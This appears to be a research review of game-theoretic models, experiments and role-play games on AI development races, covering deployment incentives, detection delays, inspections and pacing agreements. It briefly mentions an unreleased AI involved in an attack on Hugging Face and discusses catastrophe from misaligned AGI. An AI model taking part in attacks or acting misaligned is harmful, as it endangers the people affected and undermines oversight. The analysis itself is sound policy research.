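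If a competitor thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the size of the catastrophe matters again, and a larger one gives the competitor more reason to hurry. If it believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first lowers its expected loss from a catastrophe by 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy an AGI even if it expected no profit. Tan therefore doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race. If the disaster convinced both sides that a catastrophe would be larger, and each still thought its own AI was safer, both would hurry more.

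Tan offers two remedies. One is a penalty that only the developer who deploys unsafe AGI has to pay. Because the follower doesn't pay it, the penalty doesn't cancel out when a developer compares leading with following. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D would make competitors wait until deployment was good for both of them together. In the example, a penalty of 200 would make them wait until AGI was worth 62.5. A penalty of D would be too small, because a developer disregards its own loss from a catastrophe, which it would also suffer as a follower. The penalty therefore has to cover both developers' losses, and it would have to be larger still to account for everyone else's.

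Tan wants developers to deposit the penalty money in advance, because nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe. A developer would forfeit its deposit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. But his formula applies the penalty only when the AGI turns out to be misaligned, which happens 20% of the time in the example. A penalty that always applies can be smaller, because forfeiting 40 for certain would deter a developer as much as a 20% chance of losing 200.

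Even 40 is more than the AGI in the example is worth, and no company could deposit enough to cover the end of civilisation. Tan accepts this but thinks smaller deposits would still help, particularly against disasters that people could survive. The deposit would also be only as useful as the certificate, since a developer whose dangerous AGI passed the examination would get its money back.

His other remedy is to give the loser part of the prize. If the follower received 40% of AGI's value in the example, competitors would again wait until AGI was worth 62.5. If D were 1,000, the share would have to be about 49%. With equal shares, neither side would want to go first merely to beat the other. This resembles a windfall clause, except that the money goes to the rival instead of good causes. The winner would have the same temptation to break its promise.

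Tan thinks governments would need prize-sharing to make monitoring safe. The leader can take its time if inspectors confirm that a rival is years away, but if they find the leader is about to finish, the rival may deploy whatever it has before it loses everything. It would have less reason to do so if it were going to receive 40% of the prize anyway.

### Whether waiting really does nothing

Tan writes that a competitor who waits "has no impact on the likelihood of global catastrophe". He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not attack avoids the war, so it has more reason to wait if the war would be more destructive.

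The statement follows from his payoffs only if the rival deploys as soon as the competitor waits. Both lines use the same π, the chance that AGI is safe when deployed, but in his model π rises with the time spent on safety research. If waiting delays the first deployment, the chance of catastrophe falls and D no longer cancels.

Suppose A can deploy now, while π is 80%, or wait for research that would raise it to 90%. AGI is worth 25, deployment costs 10 and the winner takes everything. If A waits, there is a 50% chance that B deploys immediately. Otherwise both wait for the research, and each then has an even chance of being first.

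If D is 100, A expects to lose 10 by deploying now and about 11.9 by waiting, so it deploys. If D is 200, it expects to lose 30 by deploying and about 26.9 by waiting, so it waits. A worse catastrophe does deter A, provided that B might also hold back:

| Chance that B deploys at once if A waits | A waits if D is more than |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 38 |
| **50%** | 138 |
| **90%** | 938 |
| **100%** | No D is large enough |

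The last row shows Tan's result. He argues that the competitors in his model are already racing, so each should expect the other to deploy, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins. His assumption is reasonable if B has nearly finished and can't see what A is doing, but less so if B can see A waiting and would wait too. Models in which rivals observe and respond to each other over time can reach the opposite conclusion.

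Waiting can also help a developer when its rival does go first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But they also find that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. The follower in Tan's model can't do this because the game ends with the first deployment. A developer could learn a great deal from a rival's failure, but only if the failure didn't kill everybody.

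The game ends there because Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, so a second AGI hardly matters. If the winner took much less, both companies might deploy, and each AGI could cause its own catastrophe. With an independent 20% risk each, the total risk would be 36% if both deployed and 20% if only B did. When D is 100, deploying would add 16 to A's expected losses, on top of the 10 it pays to deploy. The total of 26 exceeds the 25 that AGI is worth, so A would do better to stay out even if it was certain that B would deploy.

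## When can rivals slow down together?

In Tan's model, waiting is pointless because the rival deploys as soon as a developer holds back. But companies that develop AI over several years can watch each other, slow down when a rival does, and speed up again if the rival cheats. Three economic models from 2026 examine when that would be enough to restrain a race. As with the earlier models, nobody has measured their inputs.

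### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's improves. Development also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. This risk may grow as the technology advances, depends only on the more advanced firm, and disappears once both have stopped.

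Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 5% if its rival stood still. That month also carries a risk of disaster that would wipe out all the firm's future profits, so continuing is worthwhile only while the risk is below about 5%. Suppose a monopolist, with no rival to overtake, would gain only 3% from the same month. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology always ends up between the point where a monopolist would stop (a 3% monthly risk of disaster) and the point where a firm tied with its rival would stop (5%).

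Neither firm goes past the upper limit. Each sees immediately when the other stops, and a firm left alone at that point would lose by continuing. Either firm can therefore stop there and rely on the other to follow.

Both firms would have been better off stopping much earlier. If a month of a rival's progress costs a firm 3% of its profits, a month in which both advance raises each firm's profits by only about 2%. If they decided together, they would stop when the monthly hazard reached 2%. Each continues past that point because it ignores the profits the other loses from its progress.

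### How slow detection keeps a race going

The upper limit can fail if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and could still lose everything in a disaster that its rival causes. If the delay is long enough, each firm does better never to stop if the other keeps racing. Racing until disaster is then an equilibrium, although there are other equilibria in which both firms stop.

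In Fudenberg and Koh's simplest example, this happens when the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (r × α)

where λ is the hazard, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and r is the rate at which it discounts future profits. They illustrate it with λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1. If these are yearly rates, a race would last one year on average before disaster, and endless racing is an equilibrium only if a stop takes more than 15 years on average to detect.

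That limit is long because the race is so deadly and the firms are patient. Detection would have to be much faster in a less dangerous race between less patient firms. If λ were 0.55, β were 0.05 and r were 0.5, for example, the limit would be about five months.

If detection is fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would rather stop second, so they go somewhat past the upper limit while each waits for the other. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

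### Three zones of trust

A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever it learned. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but a company whose leaders sincerely believed that AI was harmless would behave in the same way. What the other, rational firms do depends on how likely they think it is that their rival is rational too. With the numbers above and an average detection delay of two years, the zones are:

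| Chance that the rival is rational | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| **Below about 9%** | Race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| **About 9% to 17%** | Either stop together at once or race until disaster |
| **Above about 17%** | Usually stop, and more reliably as trust grows |

If each firm puts the chance at 50%, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4.4%.

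These thresholds are low because a firm that expects disaster within a year or so has little to lose by stopping. A rational firm would be willing to stop at these levels of trust, but stopping may not save it, because a crazy rival carries on until disaster. At 17% trust, the chance that both firms are rational is only about 3%, and at 50% trust it is 25%.

Faster detection can also undermine an agreement. If two firms have agreed to stop on the same day, each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and fast detection makes this easier to check. But it also encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

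The delay determines which effect is stronger. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. With a delay of three years, they can stop together on an agreed date. If better monitoring cuts the delay to one year, checking becomes too tempting and every equilibrium is a race. If the delay falls to six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and restraint is possible again.

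### Slowing down while safety catches up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can slow down, pause and speed up again whenever they like. They add a safety threshold, the level of technology that alignment research and public institutions can currently handle. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. A technology at or below the threshold is safe, but one above it exposes both firms to a hazard that continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

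Firms that pace themselves stay exactly at the threshold speed, while firms that race go at top speed. In the simplest version, the hazard is the same at every speed above the threshold. The threshold speed as a share of the firms' top speed is g. As before, α measures how a firm's own progress affects its profits, and β measures how its rival's progress affects them.

If both firms slow down, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). Its own technology improves more slowly, but so does its rival's. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing at full speed. In either case, slowing down is worthwhile if the hazard is larger than the profit growth given up.

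This produces three regions. If α is 30% a year and β is 20%, they are:

| Speed of safety as a share of top speed | Only racing is an equilibrium | Racing and pacing both are | Only pacing is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | Hazard below 5% a year | 5% to 15% | Above 15% |
| **75%** | Hazard below 2.5% a year | 2.5% to 7.5% | Above 7.5% |

The middle region is a coordination game. Both firms would prefer to pace themselves, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows until its rival catches up, then has to race anyway and earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

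Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Funding safety research can therefore reduce the danger in two ways, by making models safer and by making firms more willing to wait. Firms are also more willing to wait when the hazard is greater. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, patience makes them more willing too, because patient firms care more about the dangerous later stages of a race.

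Tougher competition can also help rivals slow down together, because when most of what one firm gains comes at the other's expense, the two gain little if both race. If β were 28% instead of 20% in the first row of the table, pacing would be possible at any hazard above 1% a year.

In the middle region, firms could maintain the pace without a regulator or a court. Each would keep to the threshold as long as the other did, and race forever if the other ever departed from it. The threat is believable because racing is also an equilibrium. But the threat is a dangerous way to enforce an agreement, because a misunderstanding could start the race both firms wanted to avoid.

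An agreement can also come too late. When the technology is already far above the threshold, the leading firm would have to pause for a long time, giving up growth while the danger continued. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that firm prefers to keep racing, even if its rival would have been willing to slow down.

### Models that rivals can't see

Companies often use a model internally for months before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag before rivals can see a firm's progress. A firm that breaks an agreement can race throughout the lag while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. When the rival notices and speeds up, it can no longer close the gap.

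How long a lag an agreement can survive depends on the hazard. Their formula gives these results for the first row of the table if firms discount future profits at 15% a year:

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| **Below 5%** | None |
| **5.5%** | About 6 months |
| **6%** | About 1 year |
| **10%** | Nearly 6 years |
| **15% or more** | Any lag |

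Fudenberg and Koh point out that embedded evaluators, like those Amodei proposed, could shorten the lag by tracking models inside the company. This would work only if the evaluators could tell the company's rivals, directly or through a regulator, whether it was keeping to the agreement.

In their model, an AI earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. But at least one AI involved in the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased. Companies also use unreleased AIs to speed up their research, which could widen a hidden lead. Both are reasons, besides the incentive to cheat, for an agreement to cover unreleased AIs.

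### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much racing shortens development, which neither of those models does. It compares three racing laboratories with the same three under a common rule during a takeoff, the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The takeoff lasts 18 months when the laboratories race and 69 months under the common rule.

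Each of three laboratories chooses what share of its computing to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the remainder goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy the future value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and each laboratory improves its chances by arriving earlier.

Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. In Gan's calculation, a year of safety research cuts the hazard from every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard over the takeoff by enough to outweigh what the laboratory loses by waiting.

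If one of three racing laboratories waits a month, its expected payoff falls by 0.25% because profits arrive later, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize fall, for a total of 2.75%. But the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard from its own research, since the other two bear the rest. It will therefore agree to wait only if the month reduces the hazard by three times as much, or 8.25%. Under a shared rule, the laboratories count the whole hazard and are all delayed equally, so their odds of winning don't change and a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

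Gan also calculates what would happen if only one of these two pressures existed:

| | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Share of computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Race in which each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds** | 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
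| **No reward for arriving early** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even a research share of 0.06% would give the laboratories more computing for research after 69 months than they had in total at the beginning. Gan assumes that total computing doubles every six months, so by then it would be about 2,900 times as large.

A milder rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year would also lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

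The common rule in these calculations is the one that would be best for the laboratories. It leaves out the lives and property everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, and the benefits customers would miss by waiting.

### How much the contest contributes

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. If we remove the contest for the prize first, its removal accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. If we first make each laboratory count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%.

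The order matters because the effects of the two pressures multiply. If a laboratory ignores two-thirds of the hazard, the hazard must be three times as large before the laboratory will wait, whatever its reason for hurrying. The contest is its main reason to hurry, so without the contest that factor of three has little to multiply.

The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe in a race at 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if he removes it first and 20% if he removes it second. The average is 44%, so the uncounted hazard accounts for the larger part.

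### What Gan assumes

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan takes, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies, from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The same example gives a 40% chance of catastrophe if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, which Gan also uses. These figures are the group's judgements, and Gan uses them as an illustration.

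He also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing on capability research, and he sets the contest sensitivity, which measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, to produce that share. At that value, a laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals would have a 55% chance of winning the prize, up from 33% if all three were level.

This fitting largely determines how important the contest looks. Discounting and the uncounted hazard would make a laboratory demand a reduction of only 0.75% for each month of delay, so, as Gan says, the contest has to account for the rest of the assumed speed. If the true sensitivity were half as large, the race would take about 29 months and carry a 49% chance of catastrophe, compared with under 15 months and 81% if it were twice as large.

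The benefit of delay also depends on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with time, even while models do not improve. If it didn't, waiting would only prolong the exposure to dangerous models, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how quickly alignment research can succeed, but both expect extra time to help it.

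### One careful laboratory

Suppose only one of the three laboratories cut its research share to 0.06%. Its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, because with one competitor barely competing, there would be less of the prize to take from others. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if all three laboratories followed the same limit. The laboratory that limited itself would almost certainly lose the prize.

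Gan concludes that a voluntary promise by all three laboratories to go slowly would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. But the laboratories in his model choose their research share only once, so none can respond if another breaks its promise. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms sometimes keep to a voluntary agreement because they can respond when another firm breaks it.

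He also applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in his model it doesn't slow the race, but it could make the race safer. If audits led every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, slightly lower than if one laboratory had nearly stopped.

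The chance of catastrophe would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond to better safety by racing harder. In that example, they raise capability research from 50% of their computing to 75%, leaving none for customers. Under a common rule, the same safety share would reduce that chance to 4%.

### Why full publication would end the race

Gan's other remedy is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings immediately. All three would then have the same knowledge, so there would be no contest to get ahead. Each laboratory's research would also advance the models at all three, so that laboratory would bear the full hazard its research added. With both pressures gone, the laboratories would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule.

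Actual publication falls short of this, because a company that publishes after six months has a six-month lead, and one that keeps its best methods private can still race with them. Gan also doesn't consider that foreign rivals could read the findings, or that criminals or terrorists might use them. Sharing findings only among the three companies would avoid some of these problems, but they would have to trust one another not to hold anything back.

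His result therefore doesn't show that today's open-weight models slow the race. Their developers publish the finished models but usually not everything they learned while making them, and the leading American companies keep most of their best models closed.

### Why greater danger doesn't always bring restraint

Fudenberg and Koh find that a more dangerous technology makes firms more willing to slow down, while Tan finds that the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't. The results differ partly because Fudenberg and Koh increase the probability of catastrophe, while Tan increases the size of the loss. A higher probability of catastrophe delays deployment in Tan's model too. In the earlier example, halving AGI's chance of being safe from 80% to 40% would double the value at which competitors rush, from 12.5 to 25.

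The rivals in Tan's model also deploy regardless of what a firm does, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that holds back can lower the chance of disaster, since the other firm may slow down in response. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took society's losses into account. A worse catastrophe therefore gives firms more reason to hold back when doing so can help avert it.

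Greater danger can prolong the race even between firms that watch each other. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that the hazard remains after both firms stop and that continuing increases it. Suppose a firm discounts future profits at 5% a year, and another year of progress would raise its profits by 5% and the permanent yearly hazard by half a percentage point. If the hazard is already 1% a year, the increase lowers the value of the firm's future profits by about 8%, so it stops. If the hazard is already 10%, the firm expects a shorter future, so the same increase lowers that value by only about 3%, and the firm continues.

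### What rivals should know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* warns that teams often take more risk when they learn one another's capabilities. But each team in that paper's model makes only one choice, so it can't reward a rival for being careful. In the newer models, firms learn what their rivals do during the race and can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too.

It matters whether companies learn who is ahead or whether a rival is keeping its word, but the same inspection may show both. An agreement could have inspectors report only whether each company had stayed within the limits. That would be enough to expose cheating, but a company would learn less about how much faster it had to go to win.

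### What an agreement would need

An agreement would have to expose cheating before the cheater gained a lasting advantage. In the examples above, the acceptable delay in detecting cheating ranges from a few months to many years, so nobody can derive a deadline for inspectors from these models. But in the models, the deadline is tighter when companies are impatient or think the hazard is low. A limit on the share of computing that goes to research would need inspectors inside the companies.

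Rivals would also have to learn about each other's models before release. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that frontier companies publish how far they have automated their own research, so that outsiders can track the trend. These reports would help, but a company that broke an agreement could leave out the incriminating part, so someone with access would have to check them.

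An agreement to slow down would have to bind every developer close to the frontier. A law or a joint standard might bind the American companies. Gan argues that antitrust authorities should distinguish limits on the speed of research from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless.

A developer far behind may not need to join a slowdown immediately. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced firm creates danger, so a slower one adds none until it catches up. In Gan's model, every laboratory's models add to the danger, so leaving one out is riskier. If the leaders' models are the main danger, an American rule could work for a while without China, but Chinese developers would have to join before they caught up.

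IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. This would be easier before the race intensifies, since Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate even on essential safety research.

Good inspections would still not be enough if the parties disagreed about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know exactly how large the hazard is and where the safety threshold lies, but real developers don't. Under the conditions in the first row of their table, a company that put the yearly hazard at 2% would want to race, while one that put it at 10% would want an agreement. Showing the first company that its rival had slowed down would not change its mind, but evidence that its own models were dangerous might.

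## How people and language models behave in race experiments

The formal models assume that competitors work out which choice serves them best. Experiments can check this by putting people in a small race for real money. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran such a race online between pairs of strangers. Before collecting any data, they publicly registered their main predictions, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was higher and that people's general taste for risk would affect how they played. The data supported neither, and the finding in the paper's title comes from analyses they chose afterwards.

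### The rules

Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one other. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount, with A's payoff first here:

| | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
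| **A plays Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

In any single round, choosing Unsafe paid more whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group. Players who tied faced the same risk. Losers faced no risk of a setback and kept their payoffs from the rounds.

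Here is an invented race that ends after five rounds:

| Round | A | B | Payoffs | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2, 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 | 6.5 | 6 |

A wins the prize of 100 and, with 8.4 from the rounds, holds 108.4. The maximum risk of losing everything is 60%, and A played Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so A's risk is three fifths of that, or 36%. This makes A's average payoff about 69. B keeps 6.6 for certain.

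B would have done far better to play Unsafe in round 4 as well. The players would then have tied, and B would have held 58 with a 36% chance of losing it, for an expected value of about 37. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the expected value would have been about 27. The loser of the race gets so little in this game that a player who is behind has a strong reason to take risks.

### When it pays to match the rival

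Suppose that both players choose Safe or Unsafe once, for the whole race. Fernández Domingos and Han give formulas for what each would then earn on average:

| Maximum risk | Each player if both are Safe | Each player if both are Unsafe | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Safe player against an Unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
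| **90%** | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones. At 60% and 90%, the two levels in the preregistered comparison, each player does best by matching the other, as in a coordination game. A player who expected the rival to be reckless should therefore have played Unsafe at both levels, which may be one reason behaviour hardly differed between them.

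Participants could also change course every round, which makes unconditional safety a poor choice. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player can win by half a step by playing Unsafe once and Safe from then on. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, this strategy carries a 10% risk and is worth about 99 on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. The rival can defend itself by starting with Safe and then copying the other player's last move.

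Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a population of players who imitate strategies that earn more. When players imitate success closely, nearly all choices are Unsafe when the maximum is 60%, and almost none are when it is 90%. Real participants didn't change their behaviour in this way. The model fits their behaviour only if its players favour better-paying strategies weakly.

### What the participants did

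Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. On average they played Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

In a simple comparison, the 10% group took significantly more risks than the other two. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing their first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference in risk-taking was no longer significant in an analysis that controlled for nationality, age, sex, risk preference and the influence of paired players on each other.

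Before the race, each person chose one of six gambles as a measure of their taste for risk. People who chose the riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

The rival's last move better predicted a player's next move. In the fullest analysis, among players who had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607). This would raise an even chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

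The effect is smaller in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being generally more inclined to play Unsafe than others. There the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3. The p-value, the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if none existed, is 0.057, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Some of what looks like copying may therefore come from pairs who were reckless or careful throughout.

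The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This was barely significant (p = 0.048) in the analysis that controlled for the player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) in the one that didn't. For players who had just played Unsafe, the estimate links a lead to slightly more risk. In simpler analyses that combine all these situations, leaders were no less likely than followers to play Unsafe.

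Falling behind could still make players take more risks. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders at any moment include many people who like to play Unsafe, which could hide this effect. To separate the effect of falling behind from players' existing preferences, researchers would have to put people ahead or behind at random.

### What the experiment leaves out

A setback in this experiment's race hurts only the winner, whereas the catastrophe people fear from AI would hurt everyone. The argument that racing brings too much risk depends on developers ignoring the harm to others, and the experiment does not test whether people would do that. If one player's setback had ruined both, participants might have been more careful, or they might have reasoned that their rival would cause such a setback anyway.

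The experiment also can't show how much risk rivalry adds, because nobody played alone. People playing alone would probably be much more careful. By the payoffs above, someone who was sure of the prize would gain about 1.4 from a single Unsafe move in a nine-round race but, with a maximum risk of 60%, lose about 7 on average through the added risk.

The participants were online recruits with an average age of 28 who played for about 20 minutes. They couldn't talk to their rivals or make agreements. An executive has far more to lose than they did, and can consult colleagues, lawyers and a board.

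Older research on contests fills some of these gaps. Fernández Domingos and Han cite experiments in which people often took more risk when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner took more of the prize. In a 2012 paper, Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found that professional weightlifters, who must announce how much they will try to lift, took the greatest risks when they were just behind the leaders. Their careers were at stake, so the pattern isn't limited to people playing for £2.

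But a weightlifter who attempts too much harms only his own result. Few earlier experiments also let players choose, over many rounds, whether to move faster at a greater risk of disaster. In 2002, Daniel Zizzo had people compete in a patent race with repeated rounds, but it was about investment under uncertainty rather than safety.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han were part of the team. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for people and for five of the models. The figures for people leave out the first round:

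| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| **People** | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| **GPT-5.4 nano** | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models took fewer risks as the maximum risk rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no steady response. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, playing Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest maximum risk and in almost none at the highest.

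GPT-5.4 nano came closest to the human averages, but it didn't play like the participants. Pham and colleagues identified eleven common patterns in the first five rounds of the races. People used all eleven, but about half of GPT-5.4 nano's races fitted none of them. All of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two patterns, and in both of these each side played safe in the first round.

Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model understood the game. They did this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba that doesn't appear in the table:

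| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **Reading off the payoffs of one round** | 100% |
| **Recalling the rules** | 97.4% |
| **Scoring a finished race** | 53.3% |
| **Working out the current state of the race** | 37.0% |
| **Updating it after another move** | 22.2% |
| **Calculating an expected payoff** | 16.7% |

A model with these scores can give a valid move every round even if it can't correctly identify who is ahead. The larger and newer models would probably score higher, but without results from the same test, we can't tell whether their moves were strategic.

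Small changes in wording also affected how Qwen played. In one trial, the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told several stories around the same rules. Some of the stories changed the model's moves when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe. Someone who understood the game would have no reason to treat the two versions differently.

In the seven models tested, changing the description of the executive they were playing from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, the taste for risk measured before the race had almost no relation to how they played.

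Races with more players gave no clear result either. GPT-5 nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The formal models usually predict that more competitors make a race more dangerous, but these results are a poor test of that because each figure comes from only 30 races and adding players also changed the payoffs.

These results are weak evidence of how companies would behave. One sentence in a prompt can turn a cautious model into a reckless one, whereas a company's decisions come from arguments among many people with money and reputations at stake. Running the same model a hundred times is also not the same as asking a hundred decision-makers. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

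### Role-playing an AI race

Role-playing games allow many more choices than Safe and Unsafe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible technologies, and it can keep these choices secret. The final technologies are forms of AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

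Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The other groups came mainly from think tanks, universities and training courses, though four sessions were at AI companies and two at insurers. In at least ten sessions, most of the players worked in AI development or governance. The list has no separate category for government departments, so the sessions are better evidence of what specialists think officials would do than of how officials would behave.

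When the teams published their research, the companies "almost always" ended up racing. They told the governments how important safety was, then often neglected it until the last moment. In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered a team about to deploy its most advanced AI the chance to delay for safety, and no team took it. Some sessions included an earlier pause, and these often ended better.

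Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that in "quite a few" games the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. A few games included nuclear weapons.

A rate of catastrophe would be hard to derive from these sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe frequencies in words rather than numbers, and facilitators filled in the standard report for only 17 of the 43 games. Even a complete count would largely reflect the game's rules, because each team that deploys an advanced AI makes its own dice roll to determine whether that AI is safe.

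The rules also encourage racing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies pull ahead unless governments act early. They also made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, to show players that progress might surprise them. Three of the four researchers helped create the game, ran the sessions and judged the results of players' actions. They acknowledge that this pushed the stories in particular directions.

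Time limits may also make players more reckless. A session lasts between four and five hours on average, so players can tell when it is nearly over. If a team breaks an agreement in the last turn, the others have no chance to respond. Real developers would have to live with the consequences, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models that prospect makes restraint possible.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see China as at least as careful as the United States, because the players who represented it gave safety a high priority. But most players were American or European, so their choices show how they imagine the Chinese government. The facilitators noticed that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

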